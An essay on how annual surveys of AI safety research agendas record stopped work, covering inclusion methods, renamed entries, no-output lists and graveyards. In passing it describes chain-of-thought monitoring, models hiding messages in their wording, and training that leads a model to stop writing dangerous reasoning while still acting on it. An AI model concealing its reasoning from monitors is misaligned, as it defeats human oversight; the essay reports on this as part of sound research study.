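# How surveys of AI safety research record abandoned agendas

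## What agenda surveys are and why they matter for stopped research

Technical AI safety is the branch of AI research that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Researchers work on getting models to follow instructions, understanding how they work internally, testing them for dangerous behaviour, and limiting the damage a badly behaved model could do. They mostly leave law and policy to others. The field has no agreed method. Its researchers pursue dozens of separate lines of work, and every year or so someone compiles a list of these lines of work.

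Agenda surveys are lists that mainly show what research is going on now. But when work on a listed agenda stops, whoever compiles the next survey has to decide what to do with its entry, so the surveys have also become, partly by accident, a partial record of abandoned research. That record could help researchers avoid repeating a failure or pick up an idea that others dropped too early, if they can tell which is which.

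### What counts as an agenda

An agenda is a line of research that spans several papers and has a shared aim, a shared method or a common group of people. Debate is one example. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a person who cannot check the answer herself, and she picks the winner. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, so that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still get honest answers from them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the most recent of the large surveys, lists three papers from this agenda, each by a different set of authors: a new theoretical protocol for debate, a study of whether debate helps in assessing controversial claims, and a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe.

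Research agendas don't have clear boundaries. Arb Research describes an agenda as an abstraction in "a messy many-to-many relation" with papers and organisations, and gives two extremes. One is the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic, where a recognisable team analyses models to find the small mechanisms inside them. The other is "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs towards what people want, which occupies more than 500 people across the industry and has no leader. The head of a coherent programme can end it on a given day and say so, but nobody is in a position to end iterative alignment, so there would be no announcement for a survey to record if it faded.

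### The three shallow reviews

Gavin Leech started the best-documented series of these surveys in November 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), which he posted on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field publishes informally. Leech runs Arb Research, a small consultancy, with Charles Dillon, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*. He ended the introduction with "See you in 5 years", but the second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), came out thirteen months later, on 29 December 2024. Leech's forum name is technicalities. The third edition followed in December 2025 as an Arb Research project. It also appears among the posts of McAleese, who co-wrote the 2024 edition. The 2025 edition was still the latest as of early October 2026, but all three came out in November or December, so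 a fourth would not be due yet.

Leech wrote the 2023 edition without funding. Donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund paid for the 2024 edition, with a top-up from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded the 2025 edition. It funds many of the agendas on the lists too. Leech disclosed in 2023 that he often worked with two of the research groups he covered and had worked with a third. These ties need not have distorted any entry, and they surely make it easier to find out what became of a project. They could also make it awkward to write that a colleague's project failed, or that one's own funder stopped paying for it.

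Arb Research says the three editions contain about 200, 300 and 800 links, though the methods notes of the 2025 edition give about 700 for that year. The links go to papers, posts and organisations, and the number of agendas is much smaller, around 70 in 2025. The totals do not measure the growth of the field, because the compilers also "looked harder". The compilers describe their reviews as shallow, having spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025.

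The surveys' stated purpose has changed slightly from year to year. Leech called the 2023 edition a big index, meant among other things for a reader who wonders what happened to "the exciting idea I heard about at that one conference", which may well have been abandoned. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists more intended readers, including new researchers who need to know their options, policy people looking for someone to talk to, and funders who want to see what has already received money and how much. The compilers admit that this last aim "proves to be hard", and by 2025 they had stopped collecting public funding figures. But in the 2025 edition, Arb Research made the series' most direct promise about stopped work: "We also track things which didn't pan out."

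### The missing ratchet

Leech opens the 2023 edition by writing that existing maps of the field are mostly too old to use and that the field has "nearly no ratchet". By this he means that its members have no shared picture of who is working on what, "what is abandoned and why", or which agendas have changed their names and how they are connected. A ratchet lets a wheel turn forward but not back. A field with one would keep what it has learned, including about dead ends, and new researchers would start where earlier ones stopped.

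Leech adds that in the five years since he entered the field "the live agendas have changed completely". If so, nearly everything people worked on in 2018 had gone from view by 2023, and the missing record would be large. But this is one person's impression, and he qualifies it in a footnote, where he says that very broad topics survived and that he expects a couple of the 2023 agendas to last until 2028. Several of the inactive agendas at the back of the same edition are also listed there because the work continues under another name. Names must therefore change faster than the work does, and measuring the difference would require the record of renamings that Leech complains is missing.

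The series set itself the standard in this complaint, since Leech put the complaint at the head of the list and offered the list as an answer to it. Every edition also has a graveyard, a section for agendas, teams or ideas that the compilers think are inactive. But the reviews are primarily lists of live work, as the title of the 2023 edition states, and with an hour or two for each entry, the compilers could hardly investigate why a project ended. Preserving the field's memory was always a secondary aim, so it makes sense to ask how much the reviews help the field retain what it has learned, and even partial help would be worth having.

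### What a record of stopped work could hold

Institutional memory here means a record that outlasts the people who did the work. A single laboratory can get by for years without one, because newcomers can ask whoever was there. AI safety research, however, is spread across companies, universities, charities and individuals on small grants, and Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. If the number of people grows at that rate, about 60 per cent of those in the field at any moment arrived within the past five years, even if nobody ever leaves. Most people in the field were therefore not around for an agenda that ended six years ago, and they may not know whom to ask about it.

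A record of abandoned research could include four things, some much harder to establish than others: that the work stopped, when it stopped, what replaced it, and why it stopped. An outsider can often guess that work has stopped from a lack of new papers, although there can be other reasons for the lack. Dates are approximate. An agenda listed as live in November 2023 and in the graveyard in December 2024 may have stopped at any point in those thirteen months, or earlier if the compilers were slow to notice. To name a replacement, somebody has to recognise old work under a new label. The reason usually has to come from the people involved, because an outsider would be guessing at their motives.

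An entry can include some of these and lack the others. Ought was a charity that studied how to break hard questions into smaller steps that people could check. The 2023 edition notes that "a pivot/spinoff of some sort happened", that most of the former staff had moved to the new organisation, and that the details were unclear. It then lists the organisation behind Elicit, an AI research assistant, as active. A reader can tell that something ended and roughly where the people went, but not when or why. Ought's original research may have disappointed its staff, or a product may have looked like a better way to pursue it, and someone thinking of taking up the same research would want to know which.

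### The ways an agenda ends

"Abandoned" covers at least seven different events, and they call for different responses from whoever comes next.

| Ending | What happened | What a later arrival should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A proof or experiment showed that the central idea fails | Leave it alone, unless the result has a hole in it |
| Judged unpromising | The researchers decided that their time was better spent elsewhere | Read their argument and check whether it still holds |
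| Defunded | The money ran out or a funder withdrew it | The idea may never have had a proper test; a grant could restart it |
| Left by its people | The researchers changed jobs or interests | The idea may be sound, but much of the know-how has gone with them |
| Renamed | The same work goes on under a new label | Search for the new label |
| Absorbed | The work became part of a larger agenda or of ordinary practice | Read the literature of the larger agenda |
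| Finished | The researchers answered the question they had set | Use the result |

Real cases rarely fit a single row. In the title of a 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results for sparse autoencoders and a decision to give them lower priority. (A sparse autoencoder splits the tangled activity inside a model into many simpler features, which researchers then try to interpret.) The team had evidence against the method on the tasks it tried and used it to decide how to spend its own time, but this did not refute the method. Other researchers continued to work on the agenda these tools belong to, sparse coding. The 2025 edition lists 44 outputs under that agenda and includes the team's post among DeepMind's outputs.

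The end of a team can also be mistaken for the end of its agenda. Superalignment was a programme at OpenAI to build an AI system that could itself do alignment research. Leech estimated in 2023 that it had about 30 staff and a fifth of the company's secured computing power. When the 2024 edition came out, a reader objected that the team had dissolved and that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The reply was that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. They could both be right, since the objection was about the team and the reply was about the agenda. A year later, Arb Research noted that OpenAI had "no named successor" to Superalignment, which confirms that the team was gone but not whether work on the agenda had stopped elsewhere.

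Agendas that are renamed or absorbed into others are hard to record, because the work hasn't really stopped. The graveyard of the 2023 edition includes the line "Debate is now called Critiques and ERO", where ERO is probably short for externalised reasoning oversight, the practice of having a model reason in readable text so that people can inspect it. Yet the main list of the same edition has a live entry, from Anthropic and New York University, described as "debate 2.0". Iterated amplification, a scheme for building a trustworthy overseer in stages out of weaker ones, has an arrow pointing to its successors. One of these is recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of other AI systems. It is described as "supposedly not dead" but one of the tools that Superalignment, a team that has since dissolved, was going to build.

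Those entries at least have pointers, but "Logical inductors" is listed in the same graveyard with no note. The term refers to a mathematical account of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved. Readers can't tell from the entry whether that work was finished or failed.

When surveys don't distinguish between the reasons agendas ended, newcomers can lose time. They may spend months on an approach that somebody has already shown not to work, or see debate on a list of abandoned agendas and never read the current papers on it. Funders have to work out how much it would cost to investigate why an agenda disappeared. The 2023 edition includes a one-person agenda, on how to stop AI predictors from influencing the outcomes they predict, with $33,200 in funding. If an agenda of that size is missing from the next list, an obvious possible reason is that the grant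 ended, and another small grant might be enough to revive it. If the researcher stopped because the idea failed, that grant would be wasted. The survey later dropped funding figures, which removed one of the few clues a funder could have used to tell these cases apart from outside.

Repeating refuted work is also easier to catch than passing over a sound idea because it looks abandoned. Someone who repeats refuted work will probably find out eventually, though only after spending a project on it. Someone who passes over a sound idea may never find out, and if everyone else reads the list the same way, nobody will work on the idea.

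## How an agenda enters a review and is updated

To make a shallow review, compilers collect links, group them into agendas, arrange the agendas under headings, fill in a short standard form for each, and ask people in the field for corrections. Every one of these steps changed between 2023 and 2025. As a result, the later editions cover current work more fully, but the compilers did not set out at any step to learn why an agenda had stopped.

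### Finding the work

For *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had been working on it recently. He wrote that the list was probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties. He used public documents and private correspondence, and did not look for work by academics or ordinary companies that don't describe what they do as alignment. The rule allows even one-person projects, but nobody else could apply it and get the same list, because it depends on what Leech had heard of.

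A year later, technicalities and colleagues started from the 2023 list. They moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate section, then looked for new ones in machine learning conferences and on arXiv, where researchers in the field post most of their papers. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a more technical sister site of LessWrong, and reviewed the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty. They wrote that "the inclusion criterion is vibes", meaning that they included what seemed relevant to them.

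Arb Research's methods notes describe how, in 2025, the team collected about 300 links by hand and then decided to automate part of the job. Software gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a term some academics prefer) in the title or abstract, every paper by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and every LessWrong post filed under AI. The team added material from Twitter, conferences and workshops. A language model then removed links that looked irrelevant and made a first guess at which agenda each remaining link belonged to. The automated steps systematically missed things, so people reviewed and re-sorted everything the filter had kept. The notes give two figures for the raw collection, more than 2,000 links and 3,300. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the links made it into the review, depending on which figures are used.

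Scraping for papers is a much better way to find current work than relying on one person's memory, but it helps little with stopped work. The 2025 edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and a search for papers from those twelve months cannot find an agenda that produced none. A stopped agenda therefore stays in the record only if somebody checks each entry on the previous year's list.

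That check can fail even for active work. Steve Byrnes studies how circuits in the brain produce social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. He had an entry in 2023, under "Social-instinct AGI", but was missing from the 2024 edition when it came out, although he had been working on the agenda all year. He pointed this out in a comment, and the compilers restored the entry. It looks like all the others, so the two editions now show an unbroken record. Byrnes noticed the gap because he was still in the field and reading such lists. If he had left, the omission might have gone unreported.

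### Choosing the unit and the headings

The compilers also had to decide what counts as one entry. In 2023, Leech made no distinction between massive laboratories, individual researchers and loose networks of people working on similar things. In 2024, he and his co-authors called the agenda "an odd unit" and said their list left out exploratory research, which they described as anything without a manifesto. In 2025, Arb Research based entries on a shared aim, method or group of people. The team tried to include early-stage work but said it generally failed and mostly captured work someone could already write a paper about.

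This limits which failures the reviews can record. If two people spend four months on an idea, find that it doesn't work and move on without writing a manifesto, the idea never gets an entry, so no later edition can move it to the graveyard. Such failures are probably more common than the collapse of an established programme, and they are also the ones a newcomer is most likely to repeat unknowingly.

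The headings have changed too. The 2023 edition had four main groups (understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory) and a further heading for laboratories that pursue many approaches at once. In 2024, the compilers added "Safety by design", for attempts to avoid relying on deep learning, the training method behind current systems. In 2025, Arb Research replaced the split between "understanding" and "control" with one between "black-box" safety, which deals with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" safety, which looks at what happens inside it.

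The team also made the agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type". The 2024 edition had entries called "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez", after two researchers at the company, and "EleutherAI interp", after a non-profit research group. In 2025, the interpretability headings are nearly all methods or objects of study, such as "Sparse Coding", "Data attribution" and "Model diffing". This suits newcomers who want to know what kinds of solution people are trying. But a reader who followed EleutherAI's work through the first two editions has no heading to look for in 2025, whether or not the group did anything that year.

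Even agendas without a person's name attached are hard to follow from one edition to the next. In guaranteed-safe AI, an AI system must supply a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that its actions satisfy a safety specification. Leech had two related entries for it in 2023, both under theory, and wrote that he hoped they would merge. By 2024 there was one entry, in the group for controlling models, and in 2025 it appeared under "Safety by construction". Counting entries would suggest that an agenda was lost between 2023 and 2024, although the work had grown and attracted more researchers.

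Activation engineering, which changes the numbers inside a running model to steer its output, moved through the same taxonomy in the opposite direction. In 2023, it had one entry under understanding and another under control, and a comment on the page suggested merging them in the next edition. The 2024 edition has a single entry, under control, and in 2025 the agenda returned to interpretability. The comment probably explains the missing entry, but few people comparing the lists would look for an explanation in a comment thread.

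Comparing reviews by their headings will therefore count some agendas as abandoned when they weren't. It will also miss some that were, and the shift from entries about people to entries about types of solution makes this worse. A team's entry can end with the team, but an entry for a type of solution lasts as long as anyone publishes work of that type. If the original group gives up and three unrelated groups each publish a paper, the entry still looks active, and the reader can't tell that the people who knew the approach best have stopped working on it.

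Arb Research could have reduced this problem by listing where each 2024 entry went. Its notes on changes list the new sections, including "Better data" and "Multi-agent First", but not the old entries that the team merged, split or removed. In the methods notes, the team says that it made many such changes, and that the taxonomy is specific to 2025 and will need adapting in later years. The team also tried having a language model rebuild the taxonomy from the papers up, but the results "weren't very good".

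One way of sorting the agendas survived the reorganisation. Since 2024, the compilers have guessed which of thirteen "orthodox" alignment problems each agenda could help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the edition's website, counts the agendas for each problem. It lists 29 for the problem that goals learned in training may generalise badly to new situations, 26 for the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and none for the problem that a plan for preventing catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. The categories are stable enough to compare across years, but the assignments are guesses, and an agenda can count towards several problems. If the number for one problem fell from 29 to 20, a reader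 would still have to work out which agendas had gone and why.

### Filling in an entry

Each agenda gets the same short form. The fields have changed as follows.

| Field | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of change (how the work is supposed to make AI safer) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated full-time staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
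| Some outputs from the year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critiques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of funding | Yes, as "Resources" | Yes, if publicly announced | No |
| Five "operational criteria" | Yes, unscored | No | No |
| Orthodox problems, difficulty of the target case, broad approach | No | Yes | Yes |

There is no field for when or why work ended. The closest thing to a date is the list of outputs for a particular year, but an empty list shows only that the compilers found nothing. The critiques are a little closer to a reason, since they describe what others thought was wrong with the approach. But they are at most a clue, because people often continue with a heavily criticised agenda and may drop one that nobody has criticised in public.

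When an entry does record that an agenda ended, the information is in a field meant for something else. In 2023, Leech had an entry for a small group that began by studying the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities generalise to new situations and its alignment does not. He listed three people "in the past" in the field for names and a postmortem in the field for outputs. A year later, the change in the work of Cadenza, a volunteer group, was recorded in its summary: it used to work on concept-based interpretability and now worked on detecting dishonesty. The compilers included such facts when they came across them, but nothing in the form prompted them to look, so the same facts about another agenda could easily be missing.

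The operational criteria lasted the shortest time of any field in the review. They came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and covered whether a project had trustworthy command, the ability to keep its results private, operational security, a commitment to the common good, and an "alignment mindset". Leech scored none of them and put a question mark in entry after entry as a reminder that people in AI safety "often know little about each other". The compilers dropped the criteria in 2024 because they had made their point and the field was clutter.

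The loss of the funding figures matters more for agendas that have stopped. One example is question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), an attempt to give an AI a goal written entirely in formal mathematics, so that nothing would depend on how the AI interprets human concepts. In 2023, its entry listed at least $438,000 in resources and about three staff. In 2024, it listed $55,000 in publicly announced funding and between one and ten staff. The two sums don't measure quite the same thing, but a careful reader would notice the difference and ask what had happened. The staff estimate wouldn't prompt that question, because a team could shrink from nine people to one and stay within the range. Arb Research stopped collating the funding figures in 2025, which left only the staff estimates.

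The funding figures were never very reliable. One commenter, a researcher, found that the 2023 edition credited them with $68,000 from Lightspeed Grants, which had rejected their application. Another commenter had heard that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose software Lightspeed used, had published the figures too early. Soon afterwards, Lightspeed told the researcher that it would give them a grant after all. Many other entries had a question mark or "N/A" in place of a figure.

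The names listed in an entry are less useful than they look for anyone who wants to ask what became of an agenda. Leech explained in 2023 that they are a basic aid to orientation and not an honour. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry about using simple interpretability tools on concrete safety problems, lists ten names, including Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. A newcomer could learn a lot from Nanda about which tools have disappointed people, but is unlikely to write to Amodei to find out whether a line of research is still going.

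### Comments before and after publication

The compilers are not specialists in most of what they cover, so they rely on others to catch mistakes. Leech thanked 26 people for comments in 2023, and warned that the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. In 2025, Arb Research asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, and then 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts in their own areas. For most of the agendas that seemed silent or inactive, the team also checked with people involved to see whether it had missed any work. The team could have asked them what had happened to the agendas, but the methods notes mention only outputs and work.

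Most corrections after publication are small. Someone working on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme led by Vanessa Kosoy, wrote that it had about two full-time staff, not three to six. A year later, Alex Altair asked the compilers to rename his entry Dovetail Research, explaining that he had not yet used the new name anywhere in public writing. Without his comment, a reader searching for Dovetail in 2025 would not have found the earlier work, and a reader searching for the old name might have concluded that the work had stopped.

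At least one correction restored an agenda that had been treated as over too soon. In the 2023 edition, Leech seems to have presented manual reverse engineering, in which researchers work out by hand how part of a model works, as over. A former student of Nanda's replied that most of the work by his group of students was of this kind, and that there was plenty left to do. Leech agreed and added a note that the work was "alive and well", with three recent papers. This was one of the busiest areas in the field, and its researchers read the list within days. A small theoretical agenda might have waited much longer for someone to object.

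Starting from last year's list saves time and keeps old agendas in view, but it also carries over mistakes, sometimes even after readers have pointed them out. Under the 2024 list, a reader reposted a complaint already made under the 2023 one, that the compilers had cited a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of guaranteed-safe AI when it only summarized the plan.

Edits can remove evidence as well. Another comment in 2024 suggested removing a dead link to a critique of QACI, which its author had apparently deleted. The entry now has "none found" under critiques. That is accurate for a reader looking for a critique to read, but it makes QACI look as if nobody had ever criticised it. The compilers handled a dispute over guaranteed-safe AI better. A reader asked them to remove a critique by the researcher Adam Gleave, arguing that it gave no reasons. They kept the critique and put the reader's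 objection in a footnote.

The most serious known error is in the 2025 edition's entry for "Neglected Approaches". This is the agenda of AE Studio, a company that looks for and prototypes promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. A commenter who appears to work there pointed out that the entry's three outputs had correct links but made-up titles. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist. Its link led nowhere and contained the words "example critique", evidently a placeholder that a language model had produced. The commenter supplied the company's real outputs and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

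Arb Research's methods notes suggest how this could have happened. The team used language models to extract details such as titles from web pages, and later for final formatting, giving them one simple task at a time. The results were "closely watched and reviewed", but evidently not every link was checked. When a different reader asked how much AI had helped write the post, the compilers replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their notes on where they had used language models. That may well be true of the descriptions, but it doesn't answer the earlier commenter's question about the other entries. The compilers promise to edit in corrections, but the edition's notes on changes cover new sections and methods and don't list errors.

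In AE Studio's case, the false titles did little harm to the record of abandoned agendas, because the company was active and the links led to real publications. Similar errors could do more harm elsewhere. The compilers decide whether to list an agenda as active largely by its outputs, so a few invented papers could keep an abandoned agenda on the list for another year. An invented critique is worse in one respect, because a newcomer who reads that somebody called an approach a dangerous mirage may decide against it, and the link gives her no argument to check.

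Readers have suggested ways to keep entries current between editions. After the first edition, one reader proposed a community wiki, and another proposed that researchers maintain documents on their own agendas, with a coordinator to remind them and find new owners. After the third, one of the compilers wrote that they were thinking of replacing the annual review with one updated in real time. This would shorten the wait for corrections, but it would also remove the fixed yearly lists that now let readers notice when an entry has been dropped. For readers to keep noticing, the compilers would have to save old versions and make them easy to compare.

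## What a year without publications shows

Since 2024, the compilers' rule has been to move agendas with no public output during the year to the no-output list near the end of the review, and agendas they know to be inactive to the graveyard. The no-output list by technicalities and colleagues includes Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight agenda and Tensor Programs, a mathematical theory of very large neural networks listed under the AI company xAI.

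*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, from 2023, had no such list. Instead, Leech wrote "Present state of research unknown" beside two agendas at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. One was about teaching models ethics and the other about discouraging them from gaining power. An entry on the 2024 no-output list means much the same, since it records only that the compilers found nothing.

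In 2025, Arb Research checked most such cases with people involved and wrote that the agendas and organisations on the no-output list are "active otherwise". But the list's heading also changed, from agendas without public outputs to "Orgs without public outputs", and an organisation can stay active long after it has dropped an agenda. Anthropic, for example, was clearly active in 2024, but that didn't show whether it was still working on externalised reasoning oversight. The lack of papers is therefore often still the main evidence a reader has about a particular agenda.

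### How strong the evidence is

Suppose an active agenda produces an average of r outputs a year, and the compilers find a share c of them. If outputs appear independently and at a steady rate, the number found in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean rc, and the chance of finding none is exp(−rc). For an agenda that averages one output a year, this chance is 37 per cent even if the compilers find everything, so a small active agenda would appear inactive in more than a third of years.

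Now suppose that, before anyone looks for papers, there is a chance h that the agenda has stopped, and that stopped agendas publish nothing. Bayes' rule then gives:

chance that a silent agenda has stopped = h / (h + (1 − h) × exp(−rc))

If there are 100 agendas and h is 0.2, 20 of them have stopped, and none of those 20 has any publications that year. Some of the 80 live agendas also have none, and the probability that an agenda without publications has stopped depends on how many.

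| Outputs a year (r) | Share found (c) | Live agendas that look silent, out of 80 | Chance that a silent agenda has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 18 | 53% |

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured h, r or c for the reviews. They depend heavily on h. If only 5 per cent of agendas stop, the 83 per cent in the second row falls to 51. Whatever the value of h, a year without publications should multiply a reader's odds that the agenda has stopped by exp(rc), which is about 2.7 in the first row, 20 in the second and 4.5 in the third.

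Assuming a steady rate also overstates how strongly a year without publications suggests that a group has stopped. Research groups often release several papers together, after a long project or before a conference deadline. If an active group releases three papers at once, on average once a year, its r is still 3, but its chance of a year without publications is 37 per cent instead of 5. The chance that a group has stopped after such a year is then 40 per cent instead of 83.

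The compilers also don't miss papers at random. They may overlook everything an agenda produces because its researchers publish somewhere unexpected, or because a company keeps the work private. All organisations have private information, as technicalities and colleagues acknowledge. If a company has stopped publishing on a subject, c is zero, the formula returns h, and the silence is not evidence that the agenda has stopped. A second silent year would add nothing. For an open agenda with one output a year and a perfect search, two silent years would raise the chance that it had stopped before them to 65 per cent.

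The number of outputs listed in an entry roughly estimates rc, since it counts what the compilers found. Arb Research lists 57 outputs for red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to expose their weaknesses, but eight entries in the 2025 edition have three or fewer. Scientist AI, an attempt to build systems that model the world without acting as agents, has two. If red-teaming had no outputs next year, that would most likely mean the search was broken. The formula with rc = 2 would give a 65 per cent chance that Scientist AI had stopped if it had no outputs.

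Even that figure is probably too high, because an agenda needs at least one output to stay on the main list, so its years without any drop out of the counts. An agenda that averages one findable output a year will show an average of 1.6 in the years when it is on the main list. A year without outputs is therefore strong evidence that a big agenda has been abandoned, since big agendas hardly ever have such years, but it is much weaker evidence for the small agendas most likely to end up on the no-output list.

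### Papers that appear after the work has stopped

The formula also assumes that papers on an agenda stop appearing as soon as researchers stop working on it. But they may have a finished paper waiting for a conference decision, or a student with a thesis chapter to write up. These papers can keep the agenda on the main list after everyone has stopped working on it.

If a team gave up on its agenda in January 2025 and posted its last paper that February, the 2025 edition would still count the agenda as active. If the series keeps to its schedule, the first edition that could show a year without publications would come out at the end of 2026, nearly two years after the work ended.

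Suppose that half of the agendas that stop still have an output during the year, and that r is 3, c is 1 and h is 0.2, as before. Of 100 agendas, 86 then look live, but ten of these, or about 12 per cent, have stopped. The silent group now contains ten stopped agendas and four live ones, so the chance that a silent agenda has stopped falls from 83 to 72 per cent. The compilers can correct some of these cases if they know that an agenda has ended. But they have no particular reason to ask about an agenda with a recent paper, and the checks that Arb Research describes were for agendas that already seemed silent or inactive.

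The entry on sparse coding is a real example of how hard it is to spot leftover papers. Arb Research's list of critiques of the agenda includes Google DeepMind's post about giving this work lower priority. Yet DeepMind's Neel Nanda is a co-author of at least two of the 44 outputs in the same entry. These could be papers from before the decision or new work with his students. A reader can't tell which from the titles, and so many other people publish on sparse coding that the agenda would look active either way.

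### What happened to agendas that looked silent

In the 2023 edition, Leech listed agendas as live even when he had no outputs to list for them. For six entries on his main list, the outputs field contains only a question mark or a note that nothing was public. Under the later rule, all six would have been candidates for the no-output list.

Five of the six agendas without publications were listed as active a year later, with outputs. One belonged to the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that was seeking a mathematical way to explain and predict what neural networks do. Leech noted "Nothing public" for 2023, but technicalities and colleagues listed five outputs for 2024, and the 2025 edition has five more under "Heuristic explanations". The sixth agenda, a two-person project to define disempowerment mathematically, is missing from the active entries of 2024.

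One in six is about what a reader would expect if a fifth of agendas had stopped and a year without publications was almost no evidence either way. But six cases are very few, and Leech chose them because he believed people were working on them, so h was low to begin with. A question mark may also mean that he didn't look very hard. The standard for counting something as an output in 2024 was also low. The outputs listed for Conjecture, a company trying to build AI that reasons in more human ways, include its own statement that it had "already done a fair amount of work" on its plan.

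Teams inside companies can go quiet in the same way. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models have dangerous capabilities. In 2024, the compilers said they hadn't heard much about it since its head, Aleksander Mądry, left. A year later, Arb Research listed Preparedness among OpenAI's safety teams, so the team had outlasted its leader's departure and the quiet period.

Sometimes a search comes too early to find most of an agenda's publications. In the comments on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a reader pointed out that Leech had left out an agenda on getting useful work from untrusted models by surrounding them with safeguards. An employee of Redwood Research, the non-profit behind much of this work, replied that Redwood had a publication on "AI control" coming soon. The reader later added a link to a paper of that name, dated 2023. By 2025,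 control had 22 listed outputs. Someone judging the agenda by its publications in the autumn of 2023 would have seen only its beginnings.

The compilers' mistakes over Steve Byrnes's work and manual reverse engineering had a different cause, because in both cases the publications already existed. When technicalities and colleagues restored Byrnes's entry after his comment, they listed three outputs from 2024: a review of his year with plans for the next, a sketch of the neuroscience behind human social instincts, and a series on how people form ideas of themselves. He was the only person named in the entry, with an estimated one full-time worker, and he was publishing steadily. In 2025, his line of work appeared as "Brainlike-AGI Safety", with six outputs.

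Byrnes was missing because the compilers had lost track of him. He had not been on the no-output list either, so they hadn't judged that he had stopped publishing. If an agenda is on that list, somebody has looked for its papers and found none. When an agenda disappears without a note, the reader can't assume that anyone looked, and the formula doesn't apply.

The correction that manual reverse engineering was "alive and well" came with three papers. If a compiler has an even chance of finding each of three papers, the chance of missing all of them is one in eight. In a list of 70 agendas with three papers each, that would happen about nine times. The real number is surely smaller, because many agendas have far more than three papers, but we should expect even careful compilers to make some errors of this kind every year. The 2025 edition lists 33 outputs for reverse engineering, though under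 a broader heading.

Arb Research similarly warns in its methods notes that leaving out a paper or a researcher is "not strong negative evidence" about their relevance. The warning is about relevance rather than whether work has stopped, but both judgements rely on the same incomplete search. It comes at the end of a long document, where it is easy to miss, and the people most likely to need it are newcomers who look up only one agenda.

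Externalised reasoning oversight is the hardest of these cases to judge. The plan in the 2023 entry was for developers to read a model's reasoning and either penalise reasoning that seemed dangerous or discard models that produced it. Leech named two people, Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, and listed two outputs on whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers. A year later the agenda was on the no-output list.

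Yet the main list of the 2024 edition had a closely related entry. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, proposed separating the part of a system that reasons from the part that presents the answer, and paraphrasing the reasoning so that a model could not hide messages in its choice of words. The compilers estimated that one person was working on this and listed one output. By 2025, Arb Research had an entry called "Chain of thought monitoring", about reading a model's written reasoning to catch deception, with 17 outputs. That entry names neither Lanham nor Radhakrishnan.

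The later work also differs importantly from Anthropic's original plan. According to the 2025 entry, monitoring works only if the written reasoning stays faithful and training doesn't push the model to obscure it. Penalising dangerous-seeming reasoning can create that pressure, since the model may learn to stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them. Kokotajlo's entry had already called for keeping the reasoning "unoptimised". Part of the 2023 agenda may therefore have been dropped for a good reason while the rest of it grew. Its authors may also have moved to other work or continued in private, and the no-output list is compatible with all of these explanations.

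If the agenda usually produced two outputs a year, as it did in 2023, the formula gives a 65 per cent chance that Anthropic's own project had stopped by 2024, which may well be right. But a newcomer who took this as the chance that the whole idea had been abandoned might have given up on it a year before it became one of the more active entries in the review.

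## What the graveyard lists contain

A researcher looking for dead ends would probably start with the graveyard, since an agenda on the no-output list may not have stopped. All three graveyards are short. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* has 17 entries in its graveyard, the 2024 list has seven and the 2025 list has three. Some web copies of these posts omit headings that were links, so the 2024 and 2025 totals are minimums.

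The description of the lists changed as well. The 2023 list also appeared in *Appendices to the live agendas*, a separate post of material cut from the main survey for readability. Its introduction describes the graveyard as "ideas which seem to be dead". The heading used in 2024 and 2025, "Graveyard (known to be inactive)", is more certain and no longer refers only to ideas.

### The 2023 list

In the table below, "certainty" records any doubt Leech expressed about an entry, and "successor pointer" records anything he named that a reader could look up next.

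| Entry | Kind of thing | Certainty | Successor pointer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning: teach an AI human values so fully that it could safely act on them alone | Idea | Question mark | None | None |
| "MIRI youngbloods": younger researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Team | No doubt expressed | "See Hebbar" | None |
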